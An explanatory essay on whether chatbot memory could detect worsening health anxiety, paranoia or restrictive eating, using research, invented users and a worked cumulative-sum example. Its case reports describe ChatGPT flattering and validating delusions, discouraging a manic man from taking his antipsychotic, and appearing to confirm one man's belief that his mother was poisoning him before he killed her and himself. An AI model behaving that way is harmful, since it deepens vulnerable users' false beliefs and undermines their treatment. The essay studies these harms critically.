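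Pan's full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, and familiar symptoms frightened him less. He was also seeing a counselor and taking medication for most of that time, so ChatGPT's contribution is unclear. Still, his case is hard to reconcile with the idea that reassurance from a chatbot only makes people worse.

Research on OCD is similarly mixed. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analyzed 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. Some people asked AI for reassurance so they would stop bothering friends or parents. One wrote that friends probably thought the OCD had improved, when the questions were going to ChatGPT instead. Another preferred ChatGPT to Google because ChatGPT went into the specifics of each worry.

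A few posts were positive, including one from a person who said AI always helped them out of a spiral. Reports of ChatGPT's behavior also varied. One user said it refused to give any more reassurance, and another said it encouraged compulsions. Barkhuff concludes that current chatbots harm people with OCD, but her data can't establish that because she coded the posts alone, the sample wasn't random, and she didn't follow anyone over time.

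Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues interviewed 24 adults with OCD in 2024 for *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many were open to AI that monitored their symptoms under a clinician's supervision. They also worried about privacy and losing human contact.

### Forty questions each

Over seven months, Colin asks 40 times whether his mole could be melanoma. He asks whether melanoma can look benign, whether dermatologists miss it, and whether a photograph taken in better light would change the answer.

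Ruth, another invented user, is having treatment for breast cancer. In the same seven months she asks what temperature counts as a fever during chemotherapy, how to eat with mouth sores, what her white blood cell count means, and whether a new pain in her hip could mean the cancer has spread.

| Feature | Colin | Ruth | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 40 | 40 | No |
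| Period | Seven months | Seven months | No |
| Disease named | Melanoma | Breast cancer | No |
| Time of day | Often late at night | Often late at night | No |
| Signs of fear | Frequent | Frequent | No |
| Subject | One mole | Side effects, results, new symptoms | Yes |
| New information since the last question | Almost never | Usually | Yes |
| What she or he does with the answer | Asks again in other words | Calls the clinic, changes a meal, stops asking | Yes, if the sessions show it |

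The number of questions is the easiest feature to count, but it is useless here. Forty questions in seven months is fewer than six a month, far less than Mallon's use during his cancer scare.

The last row draws on a suggestion from Zaboski and colleagues to ask how a person knows when to stop. Someone using a chatbot for a task stops when the task is done, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. Zaboski and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested how reliably this question distinguishes the two.

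Colin fits much of the description of illness anxiety disorder: his symptoms are mild, and his worry has lasted more than six months despite a dermatologist's examination. But his questions don't show how much of the day he worries or whether the worry is damaging his life. As with Paul's celiac disease, the chatbot's only source for the dermatologist's finding is the user.

Cancer doesn't protect Ruth from health anxiety either. *Health anxiety and illness-related fears across diverse chronic illnesses*, a systematic review, found 58 studies of people with cancer, with prevalence estimates from 0 to 86 percent. A range that wide reflects differences in the studies' definitions and methods more than differences among the patients. If Ruth finished treatment with no sign of cancer but asked about the same harmless lump in her neck every night for months, her questions would look much more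 like Colin's, even though her risk of cancer is higher than his.

Colin's history could also lead a chatbot to dismiss a real warning sign. If his forty-first question mentions that the mole has started to bleed, he has new information and should see a doctor promptly. A chatbot that had learned to treat his questions about the mole as anxiety might miss the change. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by a Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him.

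## Emerging paranoia and reasonable suspicion

*Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, a 2014 review, identifies two concerns at the core of a persecutory delusion: harm is going to occur, and others intend it. Health anxiety involves only the first. Colin, who kept asking about his mole, fears that his dermatologist missed a melanoma. If he came to believe that she had found one and was hiding it from him, he would fear her as well as the disease.

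### From mistrust to delusion

*Understanding and Treating Persecutory Delusions* (Freeman, 2024) places paranoia on a continuum. Many people have a few paranoid thoughts, but only a small number have a lot of them. Persecutory delusions, at the far end, are false beliefs that people hold with great conviction despite strong evidence against them.

*The Pandemic Paranoia Scale (PPS)* describes a range of suspicion in which more serious beliefs build on common social worries and general mistrust. Fears of more severe harm are less common. *Ever-present threats from information technology* cites an English survey in which 18.6 percent of adults had felt in the past year that people were against them, while 1.8 percent had suspected plots to cause them serious harm.

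Freeman, a clinical psychologist, argues that the same causes operate along the whole range, and that people move further along it as those causes multiply or get stronger. Lawrie and colleagues, in a 2010 critique that Freeman cites, called the continuum of psychosis "scientifically unproven and clinically impractical". A chatbot with memory might detect a run of mild suspicions. If Freeman is right, these could be an early stage of something worse, with no natural point at which to start worrying, but if his critics are right, they may be of little use in predicting who will become ill.

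Paranoia can sustain itself much as health anxiety does. A man who thinks his family is poisoning him may eat only from sealed packets, and so never learn that his family's meals are safe. Freeman observes that these precautions preserve the false belief rather than protect the person. Treatment can help people learn from direct experience that they are safe enough. In a program he helped develop, half the patients whose delusions had persisted despite medication recovered from them.

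### Illness, enemies and bad experiences

The same subject can come up in health anxiety, in paranoia and in a complaint that is simply true.

| Subject | Health anxiety | Paranoia | Suspicion with good grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | This chicken may have given me food poisoning | My brother is putting something in my chicken | A coworker admitted putting laxatives in my lunch |
| Water | Old pipes may be giving me lead poisoning | My neighbor is contaminating my well | The factory upstream admitted dumping solvent |
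| Diagnosis | The doctor may have missed a cancer | The doctor found a cancer and is hiding it | The hospital left a bad scan result out of my file |

The last two columns are much harder to tell apart in a chat than in a table. If the coworker had never confessed, the person with the spoiled lunch would sound like the person who suspects his brother. Freeman stresses that people do bad things to each other and that recognizing this is not paranoia.

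Paranoia can be hard to tell from reasonable suspicion when someone has experienced medical neglect. Suppose a woman's doctors blamed her pain on stress for six years before one of them found a tumor. She now asks for copies of every scan and a second opinion on every result. Her distrust is reasonable. It would become paranoia if she concluded, without evidence, that the doctors had seen the tumor all along and wanted her to suffer.

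Her experience could also make her more likely to reach that conclusion. Freeman notes that past harm can teach people that they are vulnerable and others are hostile. Before every appointment, he reminds himself of Brendan Maher's remark that a patient holds a delusion because of "evidence powerful enough to support it". That evidence may be a real event the person has misread, so finding some truth in a suspicion doesn't show that all of it is true.

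### The clinical high-risk state

In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality and may have delusions, hallucinations or disorganized thoughts. Clinicians try to identify people at clinical high risk before a first episode. Most people who meet the criteria have attenuated psychotic symptoms, milder forms of the same experiences. For example, a student might suspect that her roommates are tampering with her food but still be able to doubt the suspicion. *Progression from being at-risk to psychosis* explains that the criteria rely on structured clinical interviews.

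*Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* (Raballo, Preti and Poletti, 2026) combines 14 studies of 4,477 people who had sought help. It estimates that 14.7 percent of those who met the criteria for clinical high risk later developed psychosis, compared with 1.6 percent of those who didn't meet them. The studies followed people for an average of three years, ranging from six months to almost ten years.

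Another meta-analysis, cited in *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis*, gives higher rates of psychosis among people who met the criteria: 14 percent after one year, 25 percent after three and 29 percent after four, with an estimated 35 percent after ten. Raballo and colleagues combined studies that had lost track of 22 percent of their high-risk participants and counted all of these people as not having developed psychosis, which may explain part of the gap. By either estimate, most people at high risk do not develop psychosis in the periods studied. The average participant in the 14 studies was about 20 years old, so we can learn little from the results about someone who first becomes suspicious at 60.

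The PQ-16 is a questionnaire of 16 true-or-false statements that helps clinicians decide whom to interview. Six or more "true" answers count as a positive result. *Symptom Overlap and Screening for Symptoms of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Psychosis Risk* gives it a sensitivity and a specificity of 87 percent each and a positive predictive value of 44 percent. These figures describe how well the questionnaire finds people at high risk of psychosis, not people who will develop it. Of 100 people with a positive result, about 44 would be at high risk. If the rates from Raballo and colleagues applied to this group, about seven of the 100 would develop psychosis over the next few years.

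Those figures come from people who were already seeking help, and *Psychotic-like experiences in non-clinical subgroups with and without specific beliefs* warns against simply applying the same cut-off to others. The questionnaire seems to work less well outside that group. *Cortical Complexity in People at Ultra-High-Risk for Psychosis Moderated by Childhood Trauma* reports that a cut-off of nine had a sensitivity of 68 percent and a specificity of 73 percent among Chinese college students.

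*Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis* tested the PQ-16, a screening questionnaire, on people in São Paulo who were not seeking help. The questionnaire had an AUC of 0.713, which means that a randomly chosen person at high risk would score higher than a randomly chosen person not at high risk about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most chatbot users who ask about food are probably more like these groups than like psychiatric patients. The questionnaire is also hard to apply to their conversations because nine of its 16 items concern hallucinations and unusual perceptions, which rarely come up in questions about food, and only five concern paranoia and other unusual beliefs.

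### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbor was poisoning him.

His trouble had started with his diet. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, but all the advice he could find was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to try cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common ingredient in remedies for insomnia and anxiety, but too much of it causes bromism, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations. In the early 20th century, bromism may have contributed to as many as 8 percent of psychiatric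 admissions.

The man first told the doctors that he took no medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal. But his blood test showed far too much chloride, which was strange because he had stopped eating it. This happened because the standard test counts bromide as chloride when there is a lot of bromide in the blood. The doctors worked this out with the help of poison-control specialists, and a more specific test later found a bromide level over 200 times the normal upper limit.

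On his first day at the hospital, he became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water he was offered. The doctors held him involuntarily, treated him with an antipsychotic, and gave him intravenous fluids to help his body get rid of bromide. He improved over three weeks, stopped the antipsychotic before he left, and was still stable two weeks after leaving.

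He needed psychiatric care because he was in danger, and medical tests because the cause was chemical. If the doctors had treated only the psychosis, he might have gone home and kept eating bromide. His belief was also partly true, since the bromide was poisoning him.

Some of his habits resemble orthorexia, though Eichenberger and colleagues do not diagnose him with it. He distilled his own water and followed an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet that had left him short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate.

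ChatGPT's part in the case is uncertain because the doctors never saw the patient's conversations with it. He recalled reading in them that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors think this probably referred to uses such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

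The man had also noticed new acne, tiredness, thirst and trouble sleeping. If he had asked a chatbot about each of these, the questions might have looked like health anxiety. An earlier session about replacing chloride would have been the best clue to what was wrong.

### What chatbots contribute to delusions

In the bromide case, the worry is that a chatbot gave dangerous information. Most of the debate about "AI psychosis", a media label rather than a diagnosis, is instead about whether talking to a chatbot can create or strengthen a false belief.

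John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, and his colleagues distinguish four roles a chatbot can play in psychosis (*What to make of ‘AI psychosis’*, Harvard Gazette, 2026). As a catalyst, it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it. As an amplifier, it worsens an existing illness. As a co-author, it helps develop a story that encourages the person to do something risky. As an object, it is what the delusion is about. Torous expected a wave of patients when he read the news reports, but it never came. He believes chatbots very rarely act as catalysts.

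Individual cases show why this is hard to settle. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using ChatGPT and asked it whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

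She recovered, but relapsed three months later after stopping her antipsychotic and losing sleep again. By then ChatGPT was running a newer model, which she found harder to manipulate, and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. She also took a prescription stimulant, had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues accept that these factors make the cause harder to establish, but they conclude from her chat logs that ChatGPT helped her first delusions to form.

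*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT praised his "spiritual awakening", played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic he had been prescribed. The drugs were a more likely cause of his illness than the chatbot, whose contribution, if any, Shah and Morrin call speculative. The effect on his treatment is clearer, because he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the antipsychotic.

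Hospital records cover more people in less detail. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers judged that 28 had AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented conversations with a chatbot, and the other 17 had used AI without apparent harm. In the AI psychosis group, the chatbot's most common role was amplifier, at 64 percent.

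Sixty-one percent of that group were in their first psychotic episode, significantly more than in the other groups. Chatbots may have helped bring on some of these episodes, but people who are becoming ill may also turn to chatbots to make sense of their experiences. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often consult search engines about their delusional perceptions early on. The review found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

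A Danish study of psychiatric records found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that there were many more cases, since the study could find only what staff had written down. He also thinks that greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes. Østergaard and Torous could both be right if many patients have delusions that involve chatbots but chatbots cause few of those delusions.

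Some researchers doubt that AI psychosis is new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, likewise describe many of the supposedly new phenomena as "old wine in new bottles". Torous accepts the comparison with radio and television, but says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, whereas a chatbot does talk back and may agree with them.

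*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who believed a chatbot had harmed them. A language model labeled the messages and found flattery or similar affirmation in more than 70 percent of those the chatbots wrote. The sample can't show how common this is among other users, because the researchers specifically recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion.

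Only three of the 19 felt that they were being watched. Pseudoscientific theories and conscious AI were much more common subjects, so this evidence is only loosely relevant to fears of poisoned food. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, describes a closer example. In August 2025, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which had at several points appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him.

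There is fairly good evidence that chatbots have reinforced delusions in some people who were already ill or becoming ill. The evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker, since nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. But a detector wouldn't have to determine the chatbot's role, because a conversation history could show a belief growing firmer whether the chatbot caused it, worsened it or merely recorded it.

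### Walter and Joanne

Walter and Joanne are both invented. Walter lives with his sister, who does the cooking. Joanne lives with a partner who abuses her.

| Month | Walter | Joanne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks why soup might taste metallic | Asks whether her partner can legally keep her bank card |
| 2 | Asks which poisons have no smell | Asks how to photograph a bruise so the date is clear |
| 3 | Tests his food with a home kit, finds nothing, and asks what the kit could miss | Asks how her partner knows where she has been, then finds a tracking app on her phone |
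| 4 | Asks whether his doctor could be helping his sister, and eats only from sealed packets | Asks whether a drug could explain an evening she can't remember, and stops drinking anything her partner pours |

By the fourth month, Walter and Joanne each believe that someone at home intends to harm them, and both have changed what they eat or drink because of it. Both therefore have the two concerns at the core of a persecutory delusion. They differ in whether the belief is unfounded or exaggerated, which depends on what Walter's sister and Joanne's partner have actually done.

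When Walter's test finds nothing, he looks for a poison it could have missed, and he begins to suspect his doctor too. Joanne's suspicions follow particular events, and someone else could examine the bruise or the app. Paranoia is therefore more likely to explain Walter's suspicions than Joanne's, but their histories don't prove that he is paranoid or that she isn't. Home kits do miss some poisons, and the chatbot has only Joanne's word that she found the app. Morrin and colleagues caution that a transcript is not a reliable guide to someone's mental state, since people in very different states can write similar things.

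Walter's soup might also taste metallic for a medical reason, such as a drug side effect. If so, he would have noticed something real and explained it wrongly, and a doctor who asked only about his sister could miss the cause.

Joanne's sessions would be a good comparison for testing whether a detector mistakes fear of real danger for paranoia, but they aren't a matched harmless history, because she is in danger. Calling her paranoid could hurt her badly, especially if her partner already tells her she imagines things.

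Both explanations can also be true of the same person. *Ever-present threats from information technology* lists abuse among the experiences linked to paranoid thinking. If Joanne left her partner and came to believe, without evidence, that her new neighbors were working for him, the abuse might help explain that belief without making it true. The false belief about the neighbors would not cast doubt on what she had recorded about her partner.

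## How memory could reveal a change over time

Walter's suspicions were easy to follow because a table listed his questions in order, with the month beside each. To detect a pattern like his, a chatbot would need a record of what he asked, when and how often. But companies mostly build memory to spare users from repeating themselves, and a design that does this well can lose the order of events completely.

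### What each kind of memory keeps

Chatbots can carry information from one session to the next in several ways. The table shows what each method might store about Gwen, who gave up one food after another over four months.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | What it might hold about Gwen | Would it reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Separate items that the user or the chatbot chose to keep | "Avoids dairy" | Only if items have dates and old ones stay |
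| Generated profile | A description that a model writes from many sessions and later rewrites | "Eats clean, cooks at home" | Rarely |
| Search of past chats | Passages that match a query | Earlier dinners with rice | Only if the query asks about it |
| Full transcripts | Every message she hasn't deleted | All 17 questions | Yes, if software reads them in order |
| Safety notes | Short notes about signs of serious danger | Probably nothing | No |

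Only the transcripts record the whole change, but they take the most work to use because software would have to find Gwen's few sessions about food among all the others.

Searching takes less computation, but it returns whatever resembles the query. If Gwen asks for dinners made from rice and zucchini, the closest matches are probably her other dinners. The session about getting calcium without dairy would come up only if something prompted the software to search for foods she used to eat.

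### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two main stores. One holds saved memories, which are details that a user asks ChatGPT to keep or that ChatGPT picks out as useful. The other holds information from past chats, which ChatGPT revises as the user's circumstances change. Users can read a summary of this information, though it may omit details. ChatGPT searches the history only when earlier context is likely to improve the answer. It can answer Gwen's request for dinner ideas well without that context, so her request might not prompt a search.

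Since April 2025, OpenAI has used a background process it calls dreaming to write memories from users' chat histories, and a more capable version began to reach users in 2026. The process is meant partly to keep memories current. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a memory of a planned trip to Singapore becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI's score for factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, and its score for long-term accuracy from 52.2 to 75.1 percent.

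Those tests measure whether a reply fits the user's current situation. ChatGPT could pass all of them without any record of how Gwen's diet had changed. OpenAI also tests whether ChatGPT follows preferences, such as giving a vegetarian only vegetarian recipes. If ChatGPT's memory improves by that standard, it will more reliably leave out every food Gwen has dropped.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, saves separate topics to memory as the user chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that these don't include health by default. Users can turn on a setting for sensitive topics, and then see a notice each time Claude saves one. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* suggests turning it on if, for example, users want Claude to account for a gluten allergy when it plans meals. Claude doesn't save anything retroactively,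 so someone who turned the setting on in month four would start with no stored health history. On paid plans, users can also ask Claude to search their past chats.

Claude has another feature that comes closer to showing a trend. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* describes a page with a chart of daily activity and the percentage of a user's conversations on each subject, for periods of up to a year. A user could compare two periods to see whether one subject was taking up a larger share of their conversations. But Anthropic never gives counts or percentages for sensitive or distress-related topics, and it leaves out conversations that use a health integration such as Apple Health. Where appropriate, it shows support resources beside the recap.

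Anthropic already has software that sorts a person's chats by subject and measures each subject's share, but the company has decided not to show the result for the subjects that matter here. That decision has some merit. Colin keeps asking about a harmless mole, and a chart of his melanoma questions might startle him into stopping, or it might give him something else to check repeatedly.

Google handles health information differently. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that Google's chatbot, Gemini, generates "personalized insights" from past chats when memory is on, and may use sensitive information the user has provided. Google deletes saved chats after 18 months by default, long enough to cover any of the histories described so far. Users can also save standing instructions. One example in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is "Always give me vegetarian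 recipes", which doesn't include a date or a reason.

In November 2026, Google began letting users see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers about them (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, 2026). *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (Emirates 24|7, 2026) lists categories of memory including relationships, work projects, travel and devices. These suit a personal assistant, but none of the listed categories covers how a habit has changed.

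Even if Gemini has the information to recognize a change, it might not mention it. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about health but will discuss it if the user asks. Gwen would have to ask whether her diet had become too narrow, which she may not do because she thinks it is going well.

### What "eats clean" leaves out

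Three hypothetical users have profiles that contain the line "user eats clean". Omar has eaten fish, vegetables and brown rice for ten years and asks about them twice a year. Gwen has given up most foods in four months and asks about food every week. Lena is recovering from an eating disorder. Last winter she ate only six foods, and since then she has gone back to bread, cheese and her mother's cooking, though she still prefers to eat clean.

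The line is true of all three. It has no dates, so Omar's settled habit looks the same as Gwen's new one. It also leaves out frequency, so two questions a year look the same as one a week. The most serious problem is that it doesn't show whether someone is getting better or worse, and Gwen is getting worse while Lena is getting better. A chatbot that relied on this profile to decide whom to worry about would have to treat them alike.

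A better summary would not be much longer: "Between weeks 1 and 10, stopped eating bread, cereal, dairy, tuna and red meat; none added back." A company could instruct its model to write memories this way, but the model might still replace the details with a judgment, such as "increasingly restrictive". If it based that judgment on little evidence, each later version of the profile could repeat it after the evidence was gone. A system for detecting change would therefore need to keep the original messages, or at least a way to retrieve them.

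### OpenAI's safety summaries

One existing kind of memory is meant to detect danger that develops across sessions. Suppose a user writes on Monday that a former colleague deserves to suffer, and on Thursday asks how to find out where someone lives. Thursday's question looks ordinary unless ChatGPT has some record of Monday's message.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short, factual notes meant to supply that record. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant, and how long the model should consider it.

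The summaries are separate from ordinary memory, and turning memory off doesn't stop earlier context from being used for safety in this way, which raises a question of consent.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. These are the improvements it reported:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
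|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The second row is more relevant because it concerns risk that develops over separate sessions, but OpenAI does not give the rates before and after. If the 39 percent is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 70 percent of the test conversations to 97 percent, or from 20 percent to 28 percent, which would leave most responses unsafe.

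OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factuality. Even a small factual error could do harm, because ChatGPT may use the summary again. If a summary recorded a friend's suicidal thoughts as the user's own, later replies might repeat the mistake.

In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show how many people in no danger had a summary written about them.

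For Gwen, Colin and Walter, the main limitation is that safety summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI names biology and cybersecurity as areas where similar methods might help later, but does not mention eating disorders, health anxiety or paranoia. A summary might cover Walter if he threatened his sister, but by then his suspicions would have been growing for months.

Extending the summaries to these patterns would require different rules for when to write a note and how long to keep it, as well as a longer list of topics. One alarming message can justify a note about self-harm, and the note can expire once the danger has passed. Gwen never sends an alarming message, so a system that wrote notes only for serious risk and kept them briefly would never accumulate enough to show her pattern.

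### Earlier attempts to detect a pattern

Researchers looked for worsening health worries in people's search records long before chatbots became popular. *Cyberchondria* (2009), by Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, combined a large study of search logs with a survey of 515 people. It examined escalation, in which someone starts by searching for a common symptom, such as a headache, and goes on to search for a serious illness, such as a brain tumor. Escalation depended on how much medical content people viewed, the alarming terms in the pages they visited, and their tendency to escalate. The anxiety could also continue after the search and interrupt what people did in later sessions.

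In *Studies of the Onset and Persistence of Medical Concerns in Search Logs* (2012), White and Horvitz built models to predict when people would move from searching for symptoms to searching for serious illnesses. They also studied how people suddenly returned to an old worry in the middle of unrelated searches. A chat history can show a similar pattern when questions about a mole turn up among requests for help with emails and homework.

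These studies are good evidence that a series of health questions contains information a single question lacks, but weaker evidence that software could recognize health anxiety, because a search log contains no diagnosis. Someone who moves from searching "headache" to searching "brain tumor" may have frightened herself, or may have just had a scan.

A later system asked people to name their own warning signs. In *Private Yet Social*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested WellnessBot, a chatbot they built for people with eating disorders, for ten days with 26 women, half of whom had a formal diagnosis. (This is the study cited earlier in which no participant questioned the chatbot's bad advice.) Before starting, each woman wrote a plan listing her goals, the coping strategies that helped her, and the triggers, early warning signs and symptoms that meant she needed more support.

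WellnessBot's "Indicator Detector" then compared every message with that list. If it found a match, the chatbot retrieved coping strategies from the plan and used them in its reply. A second component checked whether the message referred to something in the past and, if so, loaded related conversations. GPT-3.5 ran these checks because it was fast, and GPT-4 wrote the replies; both models are now long out of date.

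The personal list is a good idea that doesn't depend on the model. If Lena's list included skipping breakfast, a chatbot could respond to that without working out what skipping breakfast means for people in general. But the detector processed one message at a time, so it couldn't measure whether a warning sign was becoming more frequent. The study also required participants to recognize that they had a problem, because they had to say they had an eating disorder before they could join, and Gwen would not say that.

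A November 2026 Microsoft study, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, monitors the chatbot's side of the conversation instead. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues reason that software can't observe whether a chatbot has harmed someone, but can observe what the chatbot wrote. They chose eight behaviors that might lead to psychological harm. In four of them, the chatbot presents itself as human-like by claiming consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the others, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a substitute for other people, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

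The paper's best detector works in two stages. A classifier that needs little computing power picks out replies that may contain one of the behaviors, and a language model then checks only those. Averaged over the eight behaviors, the detector found 76 percent of the cases that a human annotator had marked, and 86 percent of its flags were correct. The test set was designed to include many examples of the behaviors, so a larger share of flags would probably be wrong in ordinary use. On about 10,000 replies from a large public collection of chatbot conversations, the detector flagged 1.5 percent. The first stage cut the language model's work by 97 percent, which would help any company trying to monitor hundreds of millions of users.

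Akpinar and colleagues also tested whether the behaviors recur. They used 705 conversations from the same group of people that Moore and colleagues had studied, who believed a chatbot had harmed them. Once a behavior had appeared in a reply, it was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to appear in the next one as its overall rate would predict. (They left out privacy violations, which were too rare to measure.)

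This shows that the behaviors cluster, but not that they get worse. The same numbers could arise if some conversations contained a behavior throughout and others never did. The analysis also compared neighboring replies within a conversation, so it can't show what happens across sessions over several months.

Repeated reassurance is not one of the eight behaviors, and the method would have trouble including it because the researchers chose only behaviors that can be measured from a single reply. Telling Colin that a benign mole can itch is a good reply the first time, and the fortieth reply may use exactly the same words, so neither reply on its own would show the repetition. The researchers also caution against using their flags to judge individual users.

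### A possible detection procedure

A system that recognizes the three patterns would have to combine parts of these designs. The procedure below illustrates how it might work and does not describe any company's product.

1. Extract dated observations. Software turns each relevant session into a short entry with the date, what the person said or asked, whom it concerned, and a link to the original message. Gwen's entry for week 7 might be "has stopped milk, cheese and all yogurt; gives no reason".
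2. Build the person's own baseline. The software measures what was normal for this person during an earlier period. Someone with diabetes might ask ten health questions in an uneventful week.
3. Measure change. A fixed rule compares new entries with the baseline and adds up the differences, so that slow growth counts as well as sudden jumps.
4. Reread the original sessions. If the total passes a limit, a model goes back to the full text and looks for other explanations, such as a new diagnosis, a sick relative or a school project.
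5. Decide. The system can do nothing, keep watching, or have the assistant raise the subject with the person.

A careless design would do the most damage in the first step. If the software recorded a question about a daughter's rash as one about the user's own skin, every later step would build on the mistake. The fourth step offers a chance to catch it, but only if the original messages still exist.

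Researchers have already built something like the first three steps for a different purpose. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for stress that uses smart ring data and has a three-layer memory. The bottom layer is a dated archive of about 160 measurements a day, which the chatbot never reads directly. In the middle layer, a fixed rule compares the day before each session with the average of all that person's earlier days and describes the difference in a plain sentence. In the top layer, a language model writes a cautious interpretation without diagnosing anything. Because the archive stays intact, anyone checking the system can trace a statement back to the measurements behind it.

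Shimgekar and colleagues tested the chatbot for four weeks with 60 adults, half of whom used a version that remembered only past conversations, without the ring data. Perceived stress fell by 14.2 percent in the group with ring data and by 3.6 percent in the group without it, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and they excluded anyone who reported a mental-health diagnosis or substantial distress. The study shows that a layered memory can run for a month with real users, but it did not test whether such a memory can detect an illness.

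Its rule for measuring change would also miss small, sustained differences, because it labels any difference below 5 percent "stable" and is applied to each day separately. A measurement that stayed 4 percent below the person's average for a month would count as stable every day.

### A worked example

A cumulative-sum rule avoids this by carrying small differences forward. Factories use such rules to find out when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. Each week, the software takes the previous sum, adds the number of health questions, and subtracts both the person's baseline and a small allowance for ordinary variation. If the result is below zero, it resets the sum to zero:

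new sum = max(0, previous sum + this week's questions − baseline − allowance)

Dana, an invented user, normally asks a chatbot two health questions a week. The designer sets an allowance of 1 and an alarm for any sum above 8. Dana then starts to worry that her indigestion is stomach cancer.

| Week | Health questions | Questions minus 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
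| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The alarm goes off in week five. A single busy week would not have triggered it. If Dana had asked nine questions in week three and then gone back to two a week, the sum would have reached 6 and fallen by 1 each week after that. The settings are a matter of judgment. If the alarm had been set for sums above 10 instead of 8, it would not have gone off in week five. The number of false alarms a setting would produce depends on the population as well as the rule.

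Victor, who also normally asks two health questions a week, has just learned that he has bowel cancer. He asks what his scan results mean, how to prepare for surgery and what he can eat afterwards. His weekly counts are also 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, so the alarm sounds for him in week five as well. Both people really are asking more, but the counts don't show why.

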